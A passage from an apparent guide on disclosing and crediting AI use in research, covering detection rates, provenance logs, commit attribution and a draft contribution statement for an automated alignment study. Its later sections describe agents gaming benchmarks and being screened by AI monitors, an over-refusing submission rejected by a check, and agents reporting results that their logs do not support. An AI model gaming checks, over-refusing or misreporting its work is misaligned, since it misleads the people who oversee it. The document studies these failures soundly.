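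AlFayyad and colleagues contrast their 5.7% disclosure rate with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. A summary of the published version, *Self-Disclosed Use of AI in Research Submissions to BMJ Journals* (2026), gives a wider range, from 28% to 76%. Someone who uses a chatbot every week may not have used it for a particular manuscript, so this comparison overstates the gap. But even the lowest survey figure is about five times the disclosure rate. Only 15 of the 25,114 submissions disclosed AI-written code, which seems implausibly low even for medical research in 2024.

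Some declarations may never reach readers because authors make them only on the submission form. Perlis and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submissions to *JAMA Network Open*. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues, 2026) found that only 15 of 7,251 articles in the same journal (0.2%) mentioned a language model's help with the writing in their acknowledgements. Part of the difference arises because the second study counted only help with writing and included articles from 2022. The submissions also include many papers that editors rejected.

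### Disclosed and detected use

Researchers estimate undisclosed use either by looking for changes in vocabulary across very large numbers of papers or by running a detection program on each text.

Gray's estimate uses the first method. He chose eight words that language models seem to favour, including "crucial" and "pivotal", and counted articles containing at least two of them. The number of such articles never grew by more than 11.5% a year between 2017 and 2022. At that rate, there would have been about 849,000 in 2024, but he found 1.58 million. The surplus of 731,000 is about 12% of that year's articles. Pairs of colour words, such as "red" and "blue", showed no surplus, so a change in the database is an unlikely explanation.

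He and Bu also used a statistical method and found that AI text had increased at about the same rate in journals with and without AI policies. They estimate that in early 2025, about 40 papers showed signs of AI for each one that disclosed it. That ratio divides an estimated share of AI content by a share of papers, so it does not count individual papers that failed to disclose AI use, and it will be too high if they missed some disclosures. About two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use were in journals with AI policies, but about 70% of all the journals they studied had such policies. This gives little reason to think that the policies had made authors more open.

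The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) used a detector of AI-generated text, which flagged 23% of the abstracts and 10% of the methods sections submitted to its journals in 2024 (Evanko and Di Natale, *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers*). Fewer than 25% of authors disclosed their AI use, although AACR required disclosure, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025). Wolfrath and colleagues used a different detector, which flagged 195 published articles, only six of which disclosed AI help with the writing.

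### What detectors miss and mistake

Articles written before ChatGPT show how often a detector raises false alarms. AACR's detector flagged 40 of 18,467 abstracts from that period, or 0.22%. At that rate, about 26 of the 11,959 abstracts from 2024 would be false alarms. The detector flagged 2,749, so false alarms hardly affect AACR's total. They matter much more for the detector used by Wolfrath and colleagues, which flagged up to 2.2% of articles in some months before language models became popular and only 2.7% of articles overall.

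Whether a flag is reliable also depends on how many authors used AI in the first place. Suppose a detector catches 40% of papers with AI text and wrongly flags 1% of the others. (Wolfrath's detector flagged six of the 15 articles that disclosed AI help, which is 40%, although some of those may have contained very little AI text.) For 10,000 papers, the results would be:

| | 5% contain AI text | 30% contain AI text |
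|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | 200 | 1,200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 95 | 70 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 32% | 6% |
| Papers with AI text that the detector misses | 300 | 1,800 |

The same detector is wrong about nearly a third of the papers it flags in one case and about one in eighteen in the other. Neither error rate would be low enough to accuse an individual author without further evidence. The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that a paper contains no AI text, because this detector misses more than half of the papers that do.

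Authors can also remove the signs of AI, deliberately or not. In an experiment in *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers edited AI-generated abstracts. A detector then no longer recognized 18% of them as AI text, or 23% if the editors had known that AI wrote them, though the difference could be due to chance. Gray reports that several words widely known as signs of AI stopped spreading, or became less common, soon after studies of them appeared in spring 2024, while less famous ones kept spreading. Some authors may have avoided the well-known words to hide their AI use, and others just because they had learned that the words were bad style.

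The most serious limitation of these methods is that they cannot distinguish editing from generation. Neither Evanko and Di Natale nor He and Bu could separate fully generated text from translated or edited text. Some journals exempt language polishing from disclosure, so a detector can flag an undisclosed use that broke no rule. The gap between detected and disclosed use therefore does not measure misconduct.

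Text detectors also miss most of what readers want to know. Even a perfect detector would find nothing in Okafor's paper on late buses, because Claude contributed the hypothesis and the code but none of the text.

### Why authors stay silent

Many authors don't know what AI use they have to report, as Heaton found in the Oxford University Press survey. Mohapatra and Pruthi cite a survey of 777 researchers that identified two other possible reasons for not disclosing AI use. People decided for themselves that their use was appropriate, or they saw AI use as normal.

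Authors who know the rules may still worry about their reputation, as many of Oxford's respondents did. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that this worry leads to under-reporting without deliberate fraud, because the rules are ambiguous enough for honest people to choose the more flattering interpretation. It also claims that the most important work will be the least transparent, since a disclosure stays attached to a paper for as long as people cite it. The article offers no data for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with its own point that authors can't predict which papers will become influential. At most, authors might be more guarded about papers they expect to matter.

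There is some evidence that authors disclose AI editing more readily than AI drafting. In a 2025 Springer Nature survey cited by Gray, 28% of researchers had used AI for editing and 8% for generating drafts, a ratio of 3.5 to 1. In an earlier sample of disclosures, about 80% mentioned proofreading or editing and 3.5% mentioned generating text, a ratio of about 23 to 1. The survey and the sample cover different people, but the difference between the ratios is large. According to Gray, the survey also found that about half of all AI use went undisclosed, and more than three-quarters did among early-career researchers and doctoral students.

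### Whether disclosure costs trust

Authors have some reason to fear that disclosing AI use will count against them. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* reviews several experiments, most of them outside science. Schilke and Reimann found in 2025 that people place less trust in those who disclose AI use, and Reif, Larrick and Soll found that people consider known AI users less competent. The penalty seems to depend on how much the AI did. Readers discount AI-generated writing more than AI-edited writing, and they discount news headlines labelled "AI-generated" mainly when they assume that no person was involved.

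One experiment with machine-learning experts suggests the opposite. Akpinar and colleagues showed them three versions of a paper's abstract: one written by people, one written by a language model, and one edited by a model. Experts who knew how each version was produced rated all three higher than experts who had to guess, and chose the edited version most often. Readers who already suspect AI use may therefore judge it more harshly when it is not disclosed.

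*When disclosure rules are not enough* (2026) suggests that a bare statement of AI use can trigger a negative judgement before readers can assess how the authors checked the output. If so, authors who say what they checked may protect themselves as well as help readers. Mohapatra and Pruthi add that disclosing AI use in advance can help authors whose work a detector later flags for heavier use. They also warn that authors who report translation may reveal that they are not native English speakers, which could expose them to prejudice in peer review.

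Apparently no one has tested whether an AI statement by itself changes a human reviewer's rating of a paper, but *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* tested this with AI reviewers. The researchers made up to nine versions of each of 150 ICLR 2027 submissions, changing only the AI statement. Six AI systems produced 23,652 reviews, rating each paper from 0 to 10. Statements about AI help with writing, code or research made no significant difference to the ratings.

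Three of the six systems gave significantly lower ratings when the statement said that an AI agent had planned and run the experiments, analysed the results and drafted the paper, with the authors reviewing each step. The largest drop was 0.48 points, from Google's Gemini 4 Argon. All six gave lower ratings when the statement said that AI had done everything, but that version also left out the usual sentence about the authors' responsibility.

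Small drops can matter near the acceptance threshold. The researchers simulated a conference that accepted the best 27.4% of papers based on one AI reviewer, then changed the disclosure on one accepted paper at a time from "no AI" to the agent statement. For the three systems with a significant penalty, the share of accepted papers that were then rejected was 8 to 18 percentage points higher than in a second review without the change. These numbers may not apply elsewhere, because real conferences use several reviewers and the researchers tested only one wording for each level of AI use.

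They suggest that conferences might collect the statements but not show them to AI reviewers, since a reviewer should judge the work, not who or what did it. That makes sense for an AI reviewer that lowers the score in response to a statement without checking anything, but it is less convincing for a careful human reviewer, who could use the statement to decide which code or proof to inspect first.

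### Fewer credited people in *PLOS ONE*

Contribution statements might offer an indirect sign of undisclosed AI use, because a team that gives work to a model may need fewer people for it. Bianchini and Coroama looked for this sign in their sample of 117,211 *PLOS ONE* papers. They grouped the CRediT roles into six areas and calculated the share of each paper's authors credited in each area. They then projected the 2018–2021 trend forward and compared it with the actual shares after 2022, adjusting for field, team size, experience and international collaboration.

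| Area | Change in share of authors credited, 2022 to 2025 | Compared with earlier trend |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas and methods | −2.6 percentage points | Below |
| Analysis, experiments, checks and figures | −0.9 points | Below |
| Writing | −2.7 points | Below a rising trend |
| Supervision and administration | −1.4 points | Below |
| Data and software | About 0 | Below a rising trend |
| Funding and resources | Roughly stable | No reliable difference |

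Authors also took on slightly fewer areas each and overlapped less with their colleagues. These changes were concentrated in newly formed teams. Teams in which exactly the same authors had published together before showed no clear break from their earlier trends. Bianchini and Coroama think established habits made these teams slower to reorganize.

None of this shows that AI did the missing work. The study had no comparison group, so it could not rule out other changes in science after 2022 as the cause. The trend it extended also includes 2020 and 2021, which its descriptive comparison left out because the pandemic had disrupted collaboration.

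The pattern also only partly matches their prediction that effects would be stronger for data analysis, coding and writing than for ideas. The share credited with writing fell most, but the share credited with ideas fell almost as much, and the share credited with data and software ended up about where it had been in 2022. The shares credited with supervision and administration also fell, although researchers seem to use AI very little for administration.

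CRediT statements might not show work that AI took over. A researcher who used to write the whole analysis program and now corrects a model's version still gets the software role, so the number of credited people stays the same. Matching the statements with the papers' AI disclosures would not solve this, because teams that used AI without disclosing it would count as non-users.

### What readers can infer

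A missing disclosure is weak evidence that authors didn't use AI. Suppose 60 of 100 papers involved AI use that readers would want to know about, and half of those 60 disclosed it. Of the 70 papers without a disclosure, 30 would involve such use, so finding no disclosure would lower the probability of it only from 60% to 43%. If just one in ten disclosed it, the probability would fall only to 57%.

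A disclosure is better evidence of the AI uses it mentions than of the absence of others. Authors have little reason to invent help from an AI agent when admitting it may make readers trust them less, unless they work for a company that wants to advertise its model. They have more reason to write that they used AI "only" for polishing, because that is the safest use to admit. Such a statement is therefore more credible as evidence that they used AI for polishing than as evidence that they used it for nothing else.

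| What the paper says about AI | Reasonable inference | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and the venue did not ask | Almost none | Whether the authors used AI at all |
| Nothing, although the venue required a statement | Major AI use is somewhat less likely | Whether the authors overlooked or ignored the rule, or thought their use was exempt |
| The authors used no AI | They have made a claim that others could hold against them | Whether every co-author was asked, and whether they counted tools such as grammar checkers |
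| AI only polished the text | AI probably did at least that | Whether it also helped with the research |
| AI did specific research tasks | AI probably did at least those tasks | Whether it did others, and how well people checked them |

In practice, someone who wants to reuse a paper's code or data should check it just as carefully when the paper doesn't mention AI.

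## Keeping records from which a statement can be written

Authors who write a contribution statement from memory often describe their own work inaccurately, and they have far more to remember when an AI agent makes hundreds of changes in an afternoon. A better source is a provenance record, which consists of the logs, transcripts, code history and similar traces that show how a piece of work was produced. Authors need to keep these traces while they work, because some of the information can't be recovered later. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues, 2026) cites Kalinin and colleagues, who reconstructed events from a microscope's logs but could not fully recover the reasons for the decisions.

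### What to keep

| Record | Claim it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Model name, version, settings and dates of use | Which system the authors used, and when | What the system did |
| Instructions, including standing instructions to an agent | How much people specified in advance | Whether the system followed them |
| Transcripts | Who first proposed an idea, and who corrected whom | Anything people discussed elsewhere |
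| Code history | When each line entered the program, and from which account | Who or what wrote the line |
| Rejected outputs | How many attempts lay behind the reported one | Why people preferred it, unless they noted the reason |
| Notes on checking | Who checked what, and how | Whether the check was good enough |

Even the model's name is easy to lose. For *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), Lu, Deng and colleagues had AI agents write a computer-checked proof of a theorem in quantum complexity theory. They used more than a dozen models and later recovered usage records for about 30 billion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. The records lacked a date for more than a fifth of those tokens and a model name for about 2%. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* recommends recording the date of access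 as well as the version, because companies can change a model without telling its users.

Rejected outputs are worth keeping because without them nobody can tell whether a reported analysis was the only one run or the best of 40. Notes on checking are the hardest to replace, since software doesn't record when a person reads a proof. One dated line is enough if it gives who did the check, what they checked and how.

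Software can keep many of the other records automatically. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes an AI research assistant with a built-in laboratory notebook. For each action, the notebook records the tool, its inputs, the time, the model, and the files the action read or changed. It also stores a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if the contents do. The notebook can't record what happens inside a script the agent runs, so it compares the working folder before and after the run. A reader could use these records to trace a chart to a particular script, but might not learn whether a person had approved the script's assumptions.

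### Attribution lines in code

Coding agents often mark the changes they submit to a repository. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), an agent may add itself as a co-author of the commit, appear as its author, or add a line such as "Generated by: Claude". These marks require no work from the researcher, and a program can count them. However, some agents leave no mark, and a mark does not show whether a person edited the code before committing it.

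The proof by Lu and colleagues is a rare chance to test such marks, because AI sessions made every commit. Of the 2,778 commits, 464 came from accounts named after agents and another 324 listed an agent as co-author, which together make up 28.4%. The other 1,990 look like human work. Early in the project, agents running on the researchers' own computers used the researchers' Git credentials, and the team set up separate identities for them only later. Someone who relied on the marks would have wrongly credited people with most of the code.

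Other developers leave out AI attribution for social reasons. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) examined 14,300 commits from 7,393 repositories and found that most developers acknowledged AI tools in some way, but very few stated that AI had written code. An attribution line is therefore good evidence that an agent took part, but a missing line, like a missing AI disclosure, shows very little. *AgenTag* (2026) tries to identify agents from patterns in their behaviour instead. A research team can avoid this guesswork by giving each agent its own Git identity before the first commit and saving the transcripts.

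### A LaTeX package and an identifier for AI systems

João Lourenço's LaTeX package aidisclose prints an AI disclosure from a few commands in the manuscript's source file. MiKTeX's *aidisclose* (2026) lists version 1.12.0, from June. The package extends the GAIDeT checklist. CTAN's *aidisclose* explains that authors activate a code for each delegated task, name the tools and can add optional comments. An author can add a code the day they use AI for a task, and if the manuscript is under version control, its history will show when the code was added.

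The package prints what authors enter, which may be incomplete. For instance, CTAN's example declares idea generation, literature summaries and polishing. It also includes a comment that AI refined "code structure", but it activates no software task.

*AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes a public register of AI research systems, modelled on ORCID. Each system would get a permanent AI Contributor IDentifier (AICID) and a page listing its model and version, creation date and human operator. The operator would have to log in with an ORCID account to register the system. A reader who found fabricated data could then look up whom to ask. An early prototype is online.

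Authors who supply an AICID would still need to record the model version, because the operator decides when a system has changed enough to need a new identifier. One operator may register every new model, while another keeps the same identifier through several. Vidal and Monperrus also expect AICID to help publishers enforce their rules, because a submission system could detect the identifier and reject or redirect the manuscript. But this works only if authors supply the identifier, and they have a reason to leave it out if the journal rejects manuscripts that include one.

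### Whether Crossref can list an AI system

Crossref now supports CRediT roles. Its schema, the format in which publishers send article data, has included them since version 5.5, released in the summer of 2026. Crossref's *Schema 5.5 now available* explains that one contributor can now have several roles, where earlier versions allowed only one. In July, a user reported on Crossref's forum that the live system had accepted a file that Crossref's checking tool rejected. Staff were still working on the problem on 28 September but have since fixed it. Publishers may adopt the roles gradually, so many articles will have none in Crossref's data for some time.

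The schema has no way to represent an AI system as such. Crossref's publisher guide, *Contributors*, defines a contributor as "a person or organisation", and its examples put CRediT roles inside the entry for a person's name. In RCUB's forum thread *Organization as author in schema 5.5.0*, a Crossref staff member replied that an organization can be an author but that the new role element applies to people. A publisher could therefore register OpenAI as the author of a proof, but could not give it the CRediT role of formal analysis. To give Claude the CRediT role of software, the publisher would have to enter it as a person.

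The next major version may not change this. *A Look at the "Story of Crossref's Metadata Development"* (Price, 2026) quotes Crossref's plan to accept Wikidata identifiers for contributors who can't have an ORCID. Wikidata covers things as well as people, but the quoted plan doesn't mention a new type of contributor. For now, a method that Nina Falk and Claude developed together would appear in Crossref's data under Falk's name alone.

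### From records to a statement

To show how records can become a statement, suppose Ruth Okafor saved her conversation with Claude Opus 5, the analysis code and the sheet on which she timed 50 journeys for her study of late buses. She pasted Claude's code into her own editor, so the repository lists only her account as a contributor.

1. **List the tasks.** Okafor reads her records in date order and writes one line for each task, not for each message. She then goes through the fourteen CRediT roles to catch work that left no trace.
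2. **Attach evidence.** Beside each task, she notes the file and the place in it that shows who did the work.
3. **Assign roles and involvement.** She separates proposing an idea from choosing it, and writing code from testing it. If her chosen format includes a rating, she decides on it only now, with the evidence in front of her.
4. **Ask someone else to check a sample.** A colleague checks every major entry and a few random ones against the records. The colleague also picks some passages from the transcript and looks for them in the statement, since checking only the entries would never reveal an omission.
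5. **Mark what is inferred.** Okafor labels any entry that rests on memory or indirect evidence.

Her working table might look like this:

| Task | Evidence | Entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing six explanations | Claude's first reply | Conceptualization: Claude | Recorded |
| Choosing one | Okafor's next message | Conceptualization: Okafor | Recorded |
| Writing the code | The same code in the transcript and the repository | Software: Claude | Recorded |
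| Comparing the output with 50 journeys | Timing sheet and a dated note | Validation: Okafor | Recorded |
| Removing duplicate bus records | A cleaned file, saved before the conversation began | Data curation: Okafor | Inferred from the dates |

The last line could appear in the paper as "Data curation: Ruth Okafor (inferred from file dates)". The inference is reasonable, but she may have used another tool that week and forgotten.

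For a long exchange, *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* proposes a more formal way to carry out the third step. The researcher numbers the messages with real content and counts those in which one side corrected the other and so changed the next technical step, the scope or the conditions for accepting a result. The researcher counts corrections of language or format separately. A person decides the borderline cases, and the report gives the totals with and without them. These counts would help distinguish a researcher who steered a model from one who accepted whatever it produced. The method is still largely untested, since the paper's worked example stops before this stage.

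Luthra and colleagues carried out such a reconstruction on a much larger scale. One scientist directed a team of AI agents through three sets of X-ray experiments, which took more than 50 hours. A language model then read the complete transcripts twice, each time listing the ideas, decisions, findings and corrections. An item found in only one pass was kept only if two of three further checks by the model confirmed it. Repeated ideas were counted where they first appeared. About half of all decisions used another participant's input, and 59–68% of error corrections involved more than one participant. A statement naming one contributor per task would have misdescribed much of this work.

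Claude Opus 5.5 did the sorting, and the agents also ran on Anthropic's software, so the audit might have been biased in the agents' favour. The team reduced that risk by hiding the senders' names while the model labelled the messages. People and two OpenAI models also labelled samples independently. A smaller team could at least hide the names and use a model from a different company for the audit.

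Crediting an idea to whoever stated it first can still miss influence. If a model drafts a travel plan and the user then asks for a rest stop after lunch, the request is the user's, but the draft prompted it. Kim, Mindel and colleagues (2026), in *I Didn't Make the Micro Decisions*, built CoTrace, a program that looks for such links. In 638 conversations, it attributed only 11–26% of the shaping of goals to the models, but a larger share of the detailed requirements. After ten people saw an analysis of their own conversations, their ratings of who had contributed what moved by nearly two points on a five-point scale. The group was small, and the analysis may have persuaded people as well as corrected them, but such a large shift is another reason to consult the transcript before writing the statement.

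### Where records fall short

A log records actions, but only someone who understands the subject can judge their importance. A log also doesn't establish who should answer for the result. *When No One Owns the Judgment* (2026) argues that traces can inform decisions about accountability but can't determine who is responsible when an AI-influenced judgment causes harm.

Complete logs can also be too long to read. Most of the 30 billion tokens in the quantum proof project were files and error messages that the software re-sent to the models at every step. The models' own output came to about 86 million tokens, which would still take one person roughly two years to read full-time. Researchers on such a project can only check samples and important decisions. They could add a short summary to the archive, like the "inspection card" in *Inspectable AI for Science* (2026), which lists the model,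 its settings, the released files and the human oversight.

Some records contain patient data, unpublished ideas or colleagues' names. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, dealt with this by publishing a log with pseudonyms and removing titles and descriptions from some project records. They also deposited the agents' instructions and call records. If a message must stay private, authors can remove its text but keep its number in the sequence, so that readers know something is missing. *AIPOCH Open-Science* (2026) mentions this approach in its review of earlier systems.

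Copying text between tools loses the record of where the text came from, as it did in Okafor's repository. For example, if a researcher pastes ChatGPT's proposal into a conversation with Claude, the proposal appears in the Claude transcript as the researcher's own words. Writing "from ChatGPT" above the pasted text prevents this.

An AI system's summary of what it did can be a useful first draft, especially when the log is long, but every important claim in it needs a reference to the log. Luthra and colleagues cite a study in which most papers by advanced AI agents reported results that did not trace back to the agents' own logs. If a summary includes "I validated the results on new data", the system may have done so, or it may have planned to and run out of time. The authors should find the command that ran the test and its output, and leave the claim out if they can't.

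## Writing the statement for an automated alignment study

In automated alignment research, AI agents do much of the work of making other AI systems behave as intended. In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* that agents running on Anthropic's Claude models had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in language models. Their paper has no contribution statement, but it describes the work in enough detail to draft most of one.

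### Who did what in the August study

People defined the task. They picked ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). For each failure, they chose a small open model that showed it and three to five benchmarks that measured it. They also built the system that ran the agents, and limited each run to 48 hours and each method to about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

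They also chose the scoring rule. For each benchmark, it measures how much of the gap between the untrained model's score (the baseline) and a perfect score of 1 a method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

A model that improves from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions. It is zero if any benchmark fails to improve, so an agent can't do well by fixing one benchmark and ignoring the others.

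The rest of a run went like this:

1. Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of earlier methods.
2. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each proposed a method, wrote the training code, and described the method in a "mini-paper" before seeing any results.
3. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or learned from a stronger model. A second monitor compared the code with the mini-paper.
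4. If the monitors approved, the agent trained the model.
5. A separate program scored the trained model. The agent posted the result to a shared forum and started on its next proposal.

The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Anthropic's summary of the study reports that the best ones closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly held in Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI system tests another in conversation.

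Alongside the gains, scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten reported methods, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Those five still passed the study's check for lost abilities, because the test had too few questions for the check to detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

In a separate experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, the best result closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the released model.

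### What the human ideas added

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers $150 an hour to propose their own methods. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours per idea and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. They were allowed to use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the idea, but the concept had to be their own.

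The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted an idea once and never saw its score, while the agents could keep revising theirs. Luck also inflates the agents' result, because it is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts.

The researchers' ideas also served as starting points for the agents, and this use matters more for a contribution statement. In 30 new runs, the agents started from one of these ideas, and in 30 others they chose their own direction. Both groups did about equally well. In a smaller test on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either. The search began with more variety but lost it within about 20 methods.

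This suggests that a specific method from an experienced researcher adds little once the task is set up, at least for failures with good benchmarks. Claude should therefore be credited with proposing the methods in the runs without a human idea. But the finding does not show that people contributed little to the results, or even to the ideas.

Every run used the survey of earlier research, most of it presumably by people. Chen and colleagues point out that their experiment therefore doesn't test whether human ideas help. On deception, the best human idea and the best AI method both centered on training the model on its own honest answers so that pressure no longer changes them, and both cited the same earlier paper on this approach. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods built on one published technique.

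The experiment also held the benchmarks fixed, and the choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal. When a team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes, its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related, unseen benchmarks, the figures were 2% and −11.9%, so the method did worse than no training on the second. Humans decided to score methods on several benchmarks at once, and without that decision the methods might have been useless on other benchmarks.

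People also prevented a misleading success by adding a check in advance for submissions that refused too many harmless requests. In a week-long run on a larger model, this check rejected the highest-scoring submission, which got 48 points. The best submission that passed got only 22. A statement that credits people with "oversight" would leave out both decisions, which belong under methodology.

### How the studies credit people and AI

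The August paper lists Chen Yueh-Han, Jiaxin Wen and Jan Hendrik Kirchner as authors and thanks ten people for feedback. The 28 researchers are anonymous, although an appendix includes one of their proposals almost in full. The paper identifies the Claude model used for most of the research tasks, which is more than most AI disclosures offer. But it doesn't disclose which author did what, or whether AI also helped to build the system, analyse the results or write the text.

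An earlier study from Anthropic has the same gaps. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. The agents recovered 97% of the performance difference between the weak model and a strong one trained on correct answers. Two of the five people on the byline had spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%, but readers can't tell from the post which two.

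Human direction did help in that study. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) explains that the researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still recovered almost three times as much as the two authors.

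The August result may not contradict this. In April, people used loose suggestions to send the agents in different directions, while in August they gave complete methods to agents that ran on a newer model and had a literature survey. Apparently no one has tested which of these differences matters. A statement for the April study should list the starting points under conceptualization, with the names of the people who wrote them.

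*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) also has a human byline and brief thanks. Its agent starts from one example of unsafe behaviour, works out what else might trigger it, generates training examples and chooses the training settings. The post describes the agent's work clearly, but not what each of the three authors did.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) show how much more a statement can include. They gave agents the research questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, and asked people who had written the original papers to grade the results. The agents did the engineering well, but the papers they produced scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

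The paper has 24 authors, and its contribution statement names who conceived the project, built the agents, analysed the logs and graded the papers. It shows that Stephan Rabanser was on the core team and also reviewed the agents' papers as an author of one of the originals, a possible conflict that the byline would hide. Kirgis and colleagues also report three human interventions during the runs: fixing a software bug, extending the deadline by 24 hours and asking the agents to rewrite their papers more clearly. Any study of autonomous agents would benefit from such a list, because "autonomous" has no clear meaning without one.

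Their separate AI disclosure covers help with formatting, copy-editing, coding, tables and figures, and analysis of the agents' logs. It is less precise than the contribution statement because it names no models and says the team "verified AI outputs at each phase" without explaining how.

The Japanese company Sakana AI develops systems meant to produce whole papers. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes one called The AI Scientist. The paper's contribution statement has an entry for each of the eight human authors but none for The AI Scientist, even though the system generated three manuscripts that nobody modified. The team submitted these to a conference workshop with a 70% acceptance rate. One scored above the average acceptance threshold, and the team withdrew it, as planned, because an AI system had written it.

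The entries for people are still informative, because three of them mention reading many AI-generated papers to choose which to submit. Yamada and colleagues argue, correctly, that this selection did not change the three manuscripts, which the system would have produced anyway. But the selected manuscripts are probably better than papers chosen at random would have been.

The company's earlier preprint, *The AI Scientist-v2* by Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), credits people for the same kind of reading. *The Agentic Scientist* by Lange, Grillotti and colleagues (2026) credits Rujikorn Charakorn with building the software that verifies papers and audits their claims. Reading papers and building a program that checks them are different contributions, although both could be listed as "validation".

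### A draft statement for the August study

The following draft is based on the published paper, so only the authors could confirm it. "Stated" means the paper reports the work. "Team" means the paper uses "we" without specifying which of the three authors did the work.

**Human contributions**

| CRediT role | Who | Work | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Chen, Wen, Kirchner | Chose the failures and the research questions | Stated (team) |
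| Conceptualization | 28 researchers, unnamed | Proposed 30 methods | Stated |
| Methodology | Chen, Wen, Kirchner | Chose the benchmarks, models, scoring rule, checks and budget | Stated (team) |
| Software | Chen, Wen, Kirchner | Built the system that ran the agents | Stated (team); AI help not recorded |
| Validation | Chen, Wen, Kirchner | Inspected benchmarks before using them | Stated (team) |
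| Investigation | Chen, Wen, Kirchner | Implemented and tested the 30 human ideas | **Inferred:** "we implement" could include work by AI |
| Formal analysis; visualization | Chen, Wen, Kirchner | Analysed the results and made the figures | **Inferred** from the byline |
| Both writing roles | Chen, Wen, Kirchner | Wrote and revised the paper | **Inferred** from the byline; AI help not recorded |
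| Supervision | Kirchner | Oversaw the research | **Inferred** from last place in the byline |
| Project administration | Surge AI, a contractor | Recruited and screened the 28 researchers | Stated |
| Resources | Anthropic | Provided models and computing power | **Inferred** from the authors' affiliations |
| Funding acquisition | Unknown | | Not recorded |

**AI contributions**

| CRediT role | System | Work | Basis |
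|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptualization | Claude Opus 4.8 | Proposed methods for the failures that people had chosen | Stated |
| Methodology | Claude Opus 4.8 | Chose training objectives, data and settings within the rules | Stated |
| Software | Claude Opus 4.8 | Wrote the training programs | Stated |
| Data curation | Claude Opus 4.8 | Built and filtered training sets | Stated |
| Data curation | Claude Sonnet 5 | Created training data for the early version of Opus 4.8 | Stated |
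| Investigation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Surveyed earlier research | Stated |
| Investigation | Claude Opus 4.8 | Trained the small models | Stated |
| Validation | Claude Opus 4.8 | Approved code; reviewed suspected cheating | Stated |
| Validation | Probably a Claude model | Compared mini-papers with code | Task stated; model **inferred** from the rest of the system |
| Validation | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Tested trained models in Petri and judged their answers | Stated |
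| Validation | Claude Sonnet 5 | Searched the agents' logs for cheating | Stated |
| Formal analysis | Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5 | Rated the novelty of methods | Stated |
| Writing – original draft | Claude Opus 4.8 | Wrote the mini-papers, two of which the appendix reproduces in shortened or edited form | Stated |

**Degree of involvement.** During a run, the agents chose what to try without human approval. (**Inferred:** the paper describes approval only by the monitors and reports no human interventions.)

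**Joint contribution**

> Methodology, 30 runs with a human starting idea: one of the 28 researchers and Claude Opus 4.8 (joint). The researcher proposed a complete method. Claude implemented it, filled in missing details and developed it further, and was free to replace it. We have not separated their contributions to the resulting methods.

The last sentence is **inferred**, because the paper reports no such division. The complete logs might make one possible for some runs, for instance if an agent abandoned the human idea after its first few attempts. The five agents in a team shared code and results, so the statement names their model once instead of crediting each copy.

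**Human checks**

| What | Who checked it, and how | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Chen, Wen or Kirchner inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate | Stated (team) |
| Replacement graders | Chen, Wen or Kirchner confirmed that they reproduced the original grading | Stated (team) |
| Each human idea | A second expert, never the idea's author, reviewed it | Stated; expert unnamed |
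| The full set of human ideas | Surge AI reviewed it for completeness | **Inferred:** the paper says "we" but adds "before delivery", which suggests the contractor |
| Code of the ten reported methods | Unknown | Not recorded |
| Verdicts on cheating | Unknown | Not recorded |
| Questions about the paper | Chen is the corresponding author | Stated |
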